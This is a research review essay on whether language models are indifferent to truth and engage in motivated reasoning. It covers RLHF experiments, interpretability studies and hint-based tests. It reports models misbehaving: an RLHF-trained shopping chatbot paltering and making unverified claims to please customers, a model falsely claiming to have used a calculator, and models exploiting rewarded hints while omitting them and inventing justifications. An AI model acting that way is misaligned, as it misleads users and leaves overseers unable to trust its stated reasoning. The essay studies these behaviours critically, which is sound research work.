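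The last row is more awkward because the model has no score, even though it says "true" to everything and so is about as indifferent as a speaker can be. A correlation can't be calculated when the claims never vary. The fourth row has a milder version of this problem. That model says "true" unless its belief falls very low, so its beliefs determine every claim it makes, but it still scores 0.35. The index therefore mixes indifference with a bias towards saying "true".

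Correlation also ignores how strong the beliefs are. If the four beliefs were 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, a model making the first set of claims would score about 0.05, although it would be flatly asserting things it thought only slightly more likely than not. Under the rival definition of bullshit, speaking without adequate evidence, all of those claims would be bullshit. Liang and colleagues designed the index to separate honest mistakes, where a model sticks to a belief that happens to be wrong, from claims that disregard its beliefs. It can do that reasonably well, but it doesn't detect confident claims based on weak beliefs.

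### The shopping assistant

In the main experiment, a chatbot in a virtual shop advises a customer who wants a particular feature and is choosing between three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot has a table of features. Liang and colleagues took 1,200 of these scenarios and made three versions of each. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and left this unspecified in the third. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would most like to hear that it had the feature.

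They ran the scenarios on two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the immediate satisfaction of users. Another language model read each reply and classified what the chatbot had claimed. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

| The chatbot's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
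|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. When the information was missing, Llama-3-8b expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of its replies before the training and 9.7% afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

The model's measured beliefs changed much less than its claims did, which counts against the innocent explanation that the training had confused it about the facts. Liang and colleagues write that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it. This difference between beliefs and claims is the paper's best evidence for calling a model a bullshitter, since the false answers alone could have had many causes.

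Even so, the trained model wasn't wholly indifferent to the truth. It still claimed the feature more often when the product had it (97.8%) than when it didn't (67.9%), and a speaker who paid no attention to the truth would have shown no gap. It also isn't obvious that each false reply was bullshit, since a chatbot that has read that a feature is absent and says it is present looks rather like a liar. The pattern over many replies does suggest bullshit, because the model usually gives good news whatever the table contains.

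*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF produces this result by design, because human preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, leaving "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". That is too strong as a general claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which RLHF and related methods reduced false answers, including answers that repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater may well recognise a common misconception, but the customers in the virtual shop could see only a price, and the training rewarded pleasing them on the spot, so truth had little chance to affect the reward. The experiment is good evidence about RLHF under those conditions, which also hold whenever people ask a chatbot about things they can't check.

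The training also changed how the chatbot misled people. Liang and colleagues looked for four kinds of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid commitment), unverified claims, and paltering (using literally true statements to mislead). In one scenario, a customer asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Two vacuums in the product table have HEPA filters, and the table doesn't specify the filter of the third and cheapest, Option B. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b correctly recommended the cheaper of those two, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended Option B at $268 as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its value and didn't mention that its filter was unspecified.

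In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Over the same training, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Liang and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each kind of bullshit reduced the value customers got from their decisions. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training, and weasel words did slight harm before it but no detectable harm afterwards.

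### Outside the shop

The effects were much smaller elsewhere. Liang and colleagues also wrote BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, from financial advisers to dating coaches. There, the same kind of training raised each of the four categories by between 7.9% and 9.9%. On a set of political questions, the increases ranged from 4.1% for paltering to 9.8% for weasel words. Perhaps the model had an unusually clear chance to please by saying yes in the shop, or perhaps habits learned there carried over only weakly to other conversations.

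All four kinds of bullshit also became more common when the researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies that deploy chatbots write instructions of this sort, so some of what looks like a model's disposition may come from its deployer's instructions. Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, though most models used fewer weasel words.

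Liang and colleagues also computed the Bullshit Index for two OpenAI models on BullshitEval. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would make them almost perfectly indifferent, but there are good reasons to discount these scores. The researchers used only scenarios with bad news, such as a fund with high risks, so a model that believed its instructions would have nearly the same belief every time, leaving almost no variation for its claims to correlate with. They also measured the model's "claim" by whether it disclosed the bad news, although leaving something out isn't the same as denying it. Finally, the correlations reported beside the scores are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the paper's own formula, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

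The four categories are also hard to apply consistently. In the main check, which had 1,200 participants, ten people judged each reply. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims down to 0.03 for weasel words. This may be partly because participants saw only the user's question and the reply, not the facts that the assistant had and the user lacked. It is very hard to spot a misleading omission without knowing what the speaker omitted.

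OpenAI's o3-mini, the language model that did most of the judging, agreed with the majority of raters on 70% to 90% of replies, depending on the category. It always agreed with the majority when at least 80% of the raters gave the same answer, but those were the easy cases. In a second study with 300 people, participants accepted the model's verdict in 89% to 96% of individual judgments. They had read the model's reasoning first, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge probably influenced them.

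The judge's instructions listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words. These words can be evasive, but a careful doctor also uses them when the evidence is mixed. The judge found weasel words in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories. We can't tell how much of this was evasion without knowing which qualifiers the evidence justified. Empty rhetoric can also be fairly harmless. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini is instructed to sell a used red car and calls the colour "definitely eye-catching", but it also mentions the engine misfires and the accidents. The rhetoric might irritate a buyer without misleading them about anything important.

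The index also has a weakness in how it measures belief. In the shopping experiment, the belief question offered only "yes" and "no", even when the chatbot had no information about the feature. Liang and colleagues concede that first-token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The measure also relies on the model's own answers, so training that changes how a model talks to customers could also change how it answers belief questions. It is therefore a little surprising that beliefs and claims diverged so clearly, and the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact. The more serious limitation is that both RLHF models were small and already old by 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the large commercial models of 2026.

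### A circuit for declining to answer

Researchers can also look for indifference by examining the network directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for part of the network out of "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or basketball. They used it to trace which features pushed the model towards a given word, then tested their account by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and checking whether its answer changed.

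The researchers began with a name unknown to the model, Michael Batkin. When they had the model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to say. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in the network that seemed to be active by default whenever a user addressed the assistant. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, allowing the model to answer "basketball".

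The interventions mostly fitted this account. Turning up the "known answer" features made the model assign Batkin a sport more or less at random, including chess. Turning them down in the Jordan case sometimes produced uncertain replies. But turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to work. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that they tested the model only in English.

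The circuit can also fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

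This bears on Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting, which requires that the system has not assessed its content for truth. Before naming a paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku did assess roughly whether Karpathy's name was familiar, but whether he wrote that paper seems to have played no part in the decision to answer. People make the same mistake when a topic feels familiar and they assume they know the details, which we would usually call overconfidence. The model's mistake differs from Frankfurt's indifference because something inside the model does distinguish, imperfectly, between questions it can answer correctly and those it can't, and this affects whether it answers.

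The Batkin case also shows why the charge can be too broad when it is made against "the model" as a whole. The same network guesses freely when continuing a text but declines to guess when answering as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to later training, which teaches the assistant to avoid such guesses, although later training had the opposite effect in the shop.

### Why models guess

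Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain false answers without mentioning indifference. They first show that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, can be expected to produce errors even if everything in the training text is true.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting possible statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. The exact bound subtracts two corrections, one that is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and another that is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining.

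Sorting right answers from wrong ones is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model that has never read someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues adapt Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

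A model can make errors of this kind without disregarding the truth. A forecaster with too little data would make them too, although a good forecaster would admit to being unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't admit this because of how they are scored. As in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is always a better strategy than leaving a blank. They examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they favour versions that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

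Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a starker example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but only because it answers nearly every question, and it gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

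They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14% of questions, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would welcome this change, but a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

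The most informative result on indifference came from telling the models how they would be scored. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which has the same effect on incentives as deducting a point for each error, all four models did better under that scoring than when they weren't told about it. On a scale where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. They must therefore have some indication of which answers are doubtful, and it affects their behaviour when they are told that a wrong answer scores worse than abstaining. This is hard to reconcile with a speaker who "pays no attention" to the truth, and is more like a student who bluffs in an exam but takes more care when wrong answers lose marks.

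Some of the models' false answers must have come from overconfidence as well as from a habit of guessing. With penalties equivalent to three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment also doesn't show that scoring caused the habit in these models, which would require comparing versions trained under different scoring rules.

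Some public tests now penalise errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched one called AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In the current results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model too small to store many facts, which presumably declines many questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can always avoid false answers by abstaining. A low rate of false answers is therefore a sign of restraint and doesn't mean that the model is useful.

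### Nonsense questions and missing doubts

Researchers can test a supposed sign of bullshit by checking whether it appears when a model is told to bullshit. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen answered multiple-choice questions under instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. All three were right at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, but they behaved quite differently from one another when told to bullshit. They generally wrote the least reasoning when telling the truth and the most when lying or bullshitting, but the pattern varied between models, so a long chain of thought is not a reliable sign of bullshit. A model that bullshits on request is also following an instruction, which may have little in common with the careless answers that people complain about.

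BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests how well models detect bullshit rather than how much they produce. Its second version has 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three models judge whether each reply rejects the question, expresses some doubt or answers as if it were sensible. The judges include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also tested. On the model-ranking site Arena, Gostev reports clear rejection rates from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 48%. All of these models now have successors. Models often did worse when they reasoned more, perhaps because training in reasoning teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025, models from every vendor had accepted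 such questions at least half the time.

A model that answers a meaningless medical question as if it made sense has produced bullshit on almost any definition, and the large differences between companies' models suggest that training can reduce it. But the test doesn't establish why a model answers. It may not notice the nonsense, or it may notice and play along to be agreeable, which would be closer to sycophancy. *BullshitBench v2*, a critic's reanalysis of 8,000 replies, argues that the scoring favours models that refuse outright, and so confuses the ability to detect nonsense with a style of responding to it. A model that spotted the problem, explained it and then tried to answer what the user probably meant would lose marks.

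Ordinary questions come closer to testing what users need, which is some sign of when to doubt an answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so their wording had some relation to the truth. But as a way of telling wrong answers from right ones, it scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the questions didn't specify their subject, so a model had to assume one in order to answer. Of 471 attempts to answer such questions, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing, and 52% of the attempts were wrong.

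## What does it mean to say that a model engages in motivated reasoning?

Researchers say a model engages in motivated reasoning when it settles on a conclusion first and then fits its reasoning steps to it. They borrow the term from psychology, where it describes people who reason their way to what they want to believe. Researchers have found models fitting steps to an answer, but it is much less clear that models want anything. Many models now write out their reasoning, which should help readers decide when to doubt an answer, but it helps much less if the model settled on the answer first.

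### Wishes and the search for reasons

The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda counts reasoning as motivated whether the reasoner wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), or a particular conclusion (a directional goal). But people who use the term as a criticism nearly always mean the directional kind.

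On this account, people who want to believe something try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe it only if they find enough support. But what they want to believe affects what they look for. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, so she thinks she has been fair. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

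In one set of experiments, researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group was quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, and slower to recall times when they had behaved like extraverts. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to value. People changed their view of themselves only as far as their memories allowed. Kunda admits that most of the evidence for a biased search of memory is indirect.

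Critics in the 1970s doubted that wishes affect what people conclude. They argued that a flattering conclusion may look more plausible to someone because of what they already believe. The best reply comes from studies in which people freely argue for a position they reject. Their opinions often shift towards that position afterwards, but not if they have taken a tranquilliser, and they shift less if they blame their agitation on something else, such as a pill. It is hard to see why a tranquilliser would matter if they were only processing information. Nobody can run this test on a language model, because it has no known equivalent of agitation to suppress.

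Kunda considers the possibility that, even in people, the wish to reach a conclusion only prompts a slanted question, such as "Am I extraverted?", and that ordinary habits of thought then lead them to the answer. People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In a 1979 experiment, participants read about someone's behaviour and days later judged whether that person would suit a particular job. They recalled more facts that suggested an extravert if the job called for one, and likewise for an introvert, though they had no apparent stake in the answer. If all motivated reasoning worked like this, Kunda writes, the process would lose its motivational "engine". She leaves open whether motivation has a further effect, perhaps by keeping people searching until they find the support they want.

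Kunda defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome, and declines to say how the mind represents it. This makes motivated reasoning easier to attribute to machines than it first appears. Her account requires something that favours a conclusion before the reasoning starts, and a search for support that is biased towards that conclusion. It doesn't obviously require feelings, although her best evidence that motives matter comes from people who had them.

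### Honest reports of biased reasoning

Motivated reasoning is different from an unfaithful chain of thought, in which the written steps don't reflect what produced the answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) points out that a chain of thought could be a perfect record of a model's reasoning even if that reasoning was motivated.

A man who badly wants to take a job abroad might write down every consideration that occurs to him. He lists the salary, the weather and the chance to learn a language, and never thinks of his elderly parents. His list accurately records his reasoning, but it doesn't explain why only those things came to mind. It would fail a stricter standard of faithfulness, under which a report must include everything that shaped the conclusion. Asking him to be more honest wouldn't help much. Kunda describes an experiment in which people judged research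 on a question they already had views about. Telling them to be objective had no effect on their bias, but the bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the study if its results had been reversed.

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful without being motivated. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation is wrong, but only the arithmetic led Claude to 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

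In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that training models to write out their reasoning makes their answers more accurate, even though the text may not be faithful to what happens inside the model. To call a model's reasoning motivated, we need evidence that something other than the merits of the question steered it towards its conclusion, and unfaithful text alone doesn't show this.

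### Three calculations by Claude

Anthropic's researchers looked for such evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method that had revealed its circuit for declining to answer. They compared three calculations.

In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The active features included ones for the square root of 64, so the model did the calculation that its written steps described.

The second required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it had no access to, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The label fits this answer better than it fits most invented ones, because Claude also misdescribed how it got the answer, and Frankfurt thought that bullshitters always misrepresent what they are doing. But the experiment doesn't show any intention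 to mislead, and the researchers couldn't rule out calculations that their method had missed. For instance, Claude may have chosen likely digits based on the fact that cosines of random numbers tend to fall near 1 or −1, and such a guess wouldn't be wholly indifferent to the truth.

For the last calculation, the researchers kept the cosine but added a hint from the user, who said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so an answer of 4 required a cosine of 0.8. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. (The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.755.) Anthropic calls this a form of motivated reasoning.

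The researchers tested this account by suppressing features in the network. When they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude's answer moved away from 0.8. Suppressing the features for the result of the division made Claude less likely to begin its answer with an 8. When they changed the number in the hint, Claude's steps in the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested number. In the square-root problem, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

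This is unusually direct evidence of a biased search for support. Psychologists have to infer such a search from what people remember and how quickly they remember it, whereas here the researchers could interfere with the backward step and watch the answer change. The model followed the hint only on the problem where it lacked a good calculation, which resembles the limits Kunda found on motivated reasoning in people.

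But the experiment shows little about motive. The part of the mechanism that would most resemble a wish is whatever led the model to use the hint at all, and nobody has found it. The researchers' method doesn't trace how a model comes to attend to one part of a prompt rather than another, so they could only conjecture that features for sycophancy, or for using hints, might be involved.

The rest of the evidence has limits too. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find. They showed that a model can reason backwards from a hint, but not how often models do so when answering ordinary questions.

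### Comparing answers with and without a hint

A simpler test can cover thousands of questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint and once without, and classify the hinted answer by comparing the two. Suppose the model chooses B when it has no hint:

| Hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
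|---|---|---|
| C | C | Motivated |
| C | B | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |
| C | D | None of these |

The definition is counterfactual, since it depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and it doesn't require any claim about the model's wishes. The researchers removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so a changed answer is unlikely to be due to chance. They also report that models seldom switched to an option that the hint hadn't suggested. Such switches would have been common if the hinted prompts had merely made the models' answers less stable.

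Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three fairly small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on four sets of questions with three types of hint. For the "sycophancy" hint, they told the model that an expert had indicated the answer. For the "metadata" hint, they put the answer in a tag labelled as the correct choice. For the "consistency" hint, they inserted an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer, then had the user ask it to explain its reasoning.

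The consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and the metadata hints the fewest. Gemma, the smallest model, followed hints more often than the other two. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions. This again fits the idea that a favoured conclusion has more influence when the question leaves more room for argument.

The researchers then used probes to look for signs of motivated reasoning inside the models. Probes are small programs trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. The researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning didn't mention the hint, so readers would have no easy clue in the text.

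Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict to some extent whether it would switch to the hinted answer, scoring between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early probes distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the complete reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama.

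Another probe predicted which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen, on one set of questions with expert hints, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell nearly to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hinted choice as it approaches its answer. It may, but the probe could also recover the hint at the end when the model had rejected it. So finding the hint in the network's activity is not evidence that it decided the answer.

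The early predictions also have more than one possible explanation. The model might commit to the hinted answer at once and then write a justification. Or the probe might detect that the model finds the question difficult, which would make the model easier to sway without any early commitment. At the end of the reasoning, the probe may partly detect whether an answer seems right to the model, since aligned answers are ones the model would have chosen anyway and so should be correct more often than motivated ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

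### When following a hint is reasonable

The counterfactual definition applies to answers regardless of how the model reasoned, so some of the answers it classes as motivated may involve no fault.

Suppose someone is 40% confident in option B and 20% confident in each of the other three. An expert then chooses A. If experts on the subject are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to about 87% and lowers that of B to about 6%. Switching to A is reasonable, but it would count as motivated. In the experiment, the supposed expert endorsed every option in turn and so was usually wrong, but a single prompt gives the model no evidence of this.

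The consistency hints raise a different problem, because a user who sees an answer and asks the model to explain its reasoning is asking for a justification of that answer. A model that provides one may just be following instructions. The model should still correct a wrong answer, but the largest share of motivated answers came from prompts that encouraged them, which is awkward for the definition.

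The definition can also miss motivated reasoning. Someone who badly wants a conclusion may look only for evidence in its favour, even if a fair search would have led to the same conclusion. Similarly, if the user's hint had happened to match the cosine that Claude would have guessed, the model could have worked backwards from the hint and the answer would still have counted as aligned. A resistant answer may also follow a biased search that failed. Comparing final answers tests only whether a hint changed the answer, which is only part of what Kunda described.

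It seems better to look for the fault in what the model writes after following a hint. In tests of reasoning models, Anthropic compared a hint to a note slipped to a student before an exam. A student who writes that she chose A partly because of the note is being honest, but if she explains her answer without mentioning the note, there may be a problem. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, while others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

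The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. In one example, a hint on a medical question pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, and the model wrote a long explanation of why this was correct. Inventing an argument like this can't be excused as deference to an authority, even if choosing the suggested answer might be.

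The omission matters because it misleads readers about how much evidence they have. Someone who does a calculation and shows Claude the result probably wants it checked. If Claude works backwards from that result and presents the steps as its own calculation, the user appears to have two independent calculations that agree, but has only one. If Claude had written that it couldn't compute the cosine and was assuming the user's figure, the 0.8 would have done little harm.

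But saying that the model "hides" the hint may go too far, because hiding something normally means knowing about it and withholding it. The model might leave out the hint only because it imitates worked solutions in textbooks, which rarely mention that somebody told the writer the answer. Anthropic also cautions that the tests used somewhat contrived multiple-choice questions, which the models could often answer without writing out any reasoning. On harder problems, it might be harder for them to avoid mentioning what they relied on.

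### Repeating the human experiments

If models engaged in motivated reasoning as people do, the manipulations that bias people should bias models in similar ways. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by repeating four political studies that originally involved 8,558 people. They gave the same materials and questions to ten models from five companies, without assigning the models any personality, and asked each for 3,574 answers.

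One of the original studies concerned a 2007 American energy law. Participants learned which parties supported it and then rated their own support. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later sided with their party more than a control group did, while the ratings of those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law didn't differ from the control group's. The other studies covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts, and varied factors such as how sharply the parties disagreed or how strong the arguments were.

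Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions of each study by how much support they produced, and checked whether the rankings for people and models were similar. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. GPT-4o mini had both the best match, on the energy law, and the worst, in the study of drilling and immigration. Asking some of the models to explain their reasoning didn't produce a human-like pattern either.

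There were only 22 correlations because models often declined to give an opinion. Three of the ten models answered enough questions to be compared with people in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer enough in any. Refusals also depended on the condition. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, tended not to answer in the energy study when the prompt contained the directional instruction. In these cases the manipulation did affect the model, by making it less likely to give an opinion.

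Two of the studies also asked for ratings of how strong the arguments on each side were. People's ratings correlated strongly with their support for the policy (0.79 and 0.90), and the models' ratings less so (0.19 to 0.77). Pate and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models were less consistent. That may be right, but motivated reasoning would also help make people's ratings consistent, because those who favour a policy for other reasons tend to find the arguments for it stronger. The models' correlations might be lower partly because the models weren't engaging in motivated reasoning.

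These results count against the idea that models automatically copy human motivated reasoning from their training text, but they don't show that models never reason towards a favoured conclusion. An instruction to justify one's party affiliation is unlikely to bias a model that has no party. The researchers also compared average numerical ratings and didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, so they would have missed a biased argument that led to an unusual rating.

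### Giving a model a side

Researchers can tell a model to answer as a person with a particular political affiliation or other traits. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, in which assigned traits such as political affiliation, or an occupation and a goal, changed models' performance in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that partisan personas made models more polarised in the political messages they endorsed, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models the demographic profiles of the participants in one study, the models' answers still didn't follow the human pattern.

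A persona is a better proxy for a lasting preference than a hint is, because it can affect answers to many different questions. But a model with a partisan persona is following instructions. A novelist who writes a bigot's speech produces biased reasoning on purpose, and we don't conclude that the novelist reasons that way. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* likewise notes that a stated endorsement doesn't demonstrate a change of attitude.

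The favoured conclusion may also come from the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separately varies whether users reveal a political identity, whether they state an opinion, and whether the model has a persona of its own. The identities come from nine American political types defined by the Pew Research Center. An experimenter who doesn't separate these influences can't tell whether a model leans towards a conclusion because of its persona or because of the user.

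### What remains without desires

Much of Kunda's account can apply to a model. A model can have a conclusion before it starts writing its reasoning, and the cosine experiment showed a model constructing support for such a conclusion. The need for a plausible justification has a rough counterpart too, since models resisted hints more in algebra than in matters of common sense. The illusion of objectivity is harder to apply, because an illusion has to deceive someone. A model's text may look objective when it isn't, and this may well deceive the user, but nobody knows whether anything in the model could be deceived.

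The motive is the most doubtful part. In the cosine experiment, the user supplied the conclusion, so the model was in much the same position as the people who judged someone's suitability for a job and found evidence for whatever idea the experimenters had given them. Kunda discussed such people because their reasoning resembled motivated reasoning but, as far as anyone could tell, wasn't driven by a wish.

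"Hint-driven rationalisation" describes these cases better than "motivated reasoning". It names the cause that the experimenters controlled, which anyone can test by removing the hint, and it doesn't suggest that the model hoped the answer would be 4. "Rationalisation" is also a word for a human failing, but it can simply mean producing reasons for an answer that came from somewhere else. The narrower term still covers everything that Anthropic's researchers and Mirtaheri and Belkin observed.

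It doesn't cover every case, though. To show that a wish affects people's reasoning, psychologists change how desirable a conclusion is and keep the evidence the same. Adding a hint changes the evidence, because the hint is itself evidence about the answer, even if it is poor evidence. Howe and Carroll came closer to the psychologists' method by changing what a model's training had rewarded. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on choices such as those between a small reward now and a larger one later, or between a safe option and a risky one. For example, they rewarded one copy for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the risky one. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite choice.

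As training went on, the copies increasingly recommended what they had been rewarded for and argued that the principles supported it. The copy trained to be cautious found reasons for caution in principles that supported taking risks, and the copy trained to take risks did the reverse. Nothing in the prompt suggested these answers, and it contained reasons against them. The favoured conclusion came from a lasting feature of the model, which is a preference in at least a thin sense.

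The experiment has weaknesses. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and another language model judged how motivated its reasoning was. However, one of the researchers independently rated 50 examples on a five-point scale and came within one point of the judge on 46 of them. In the main version, the prompt on these tasks asked the model to say which answer it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which strongly encourages justification after the fact. When the researchers removed this request, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, but less smoothly.

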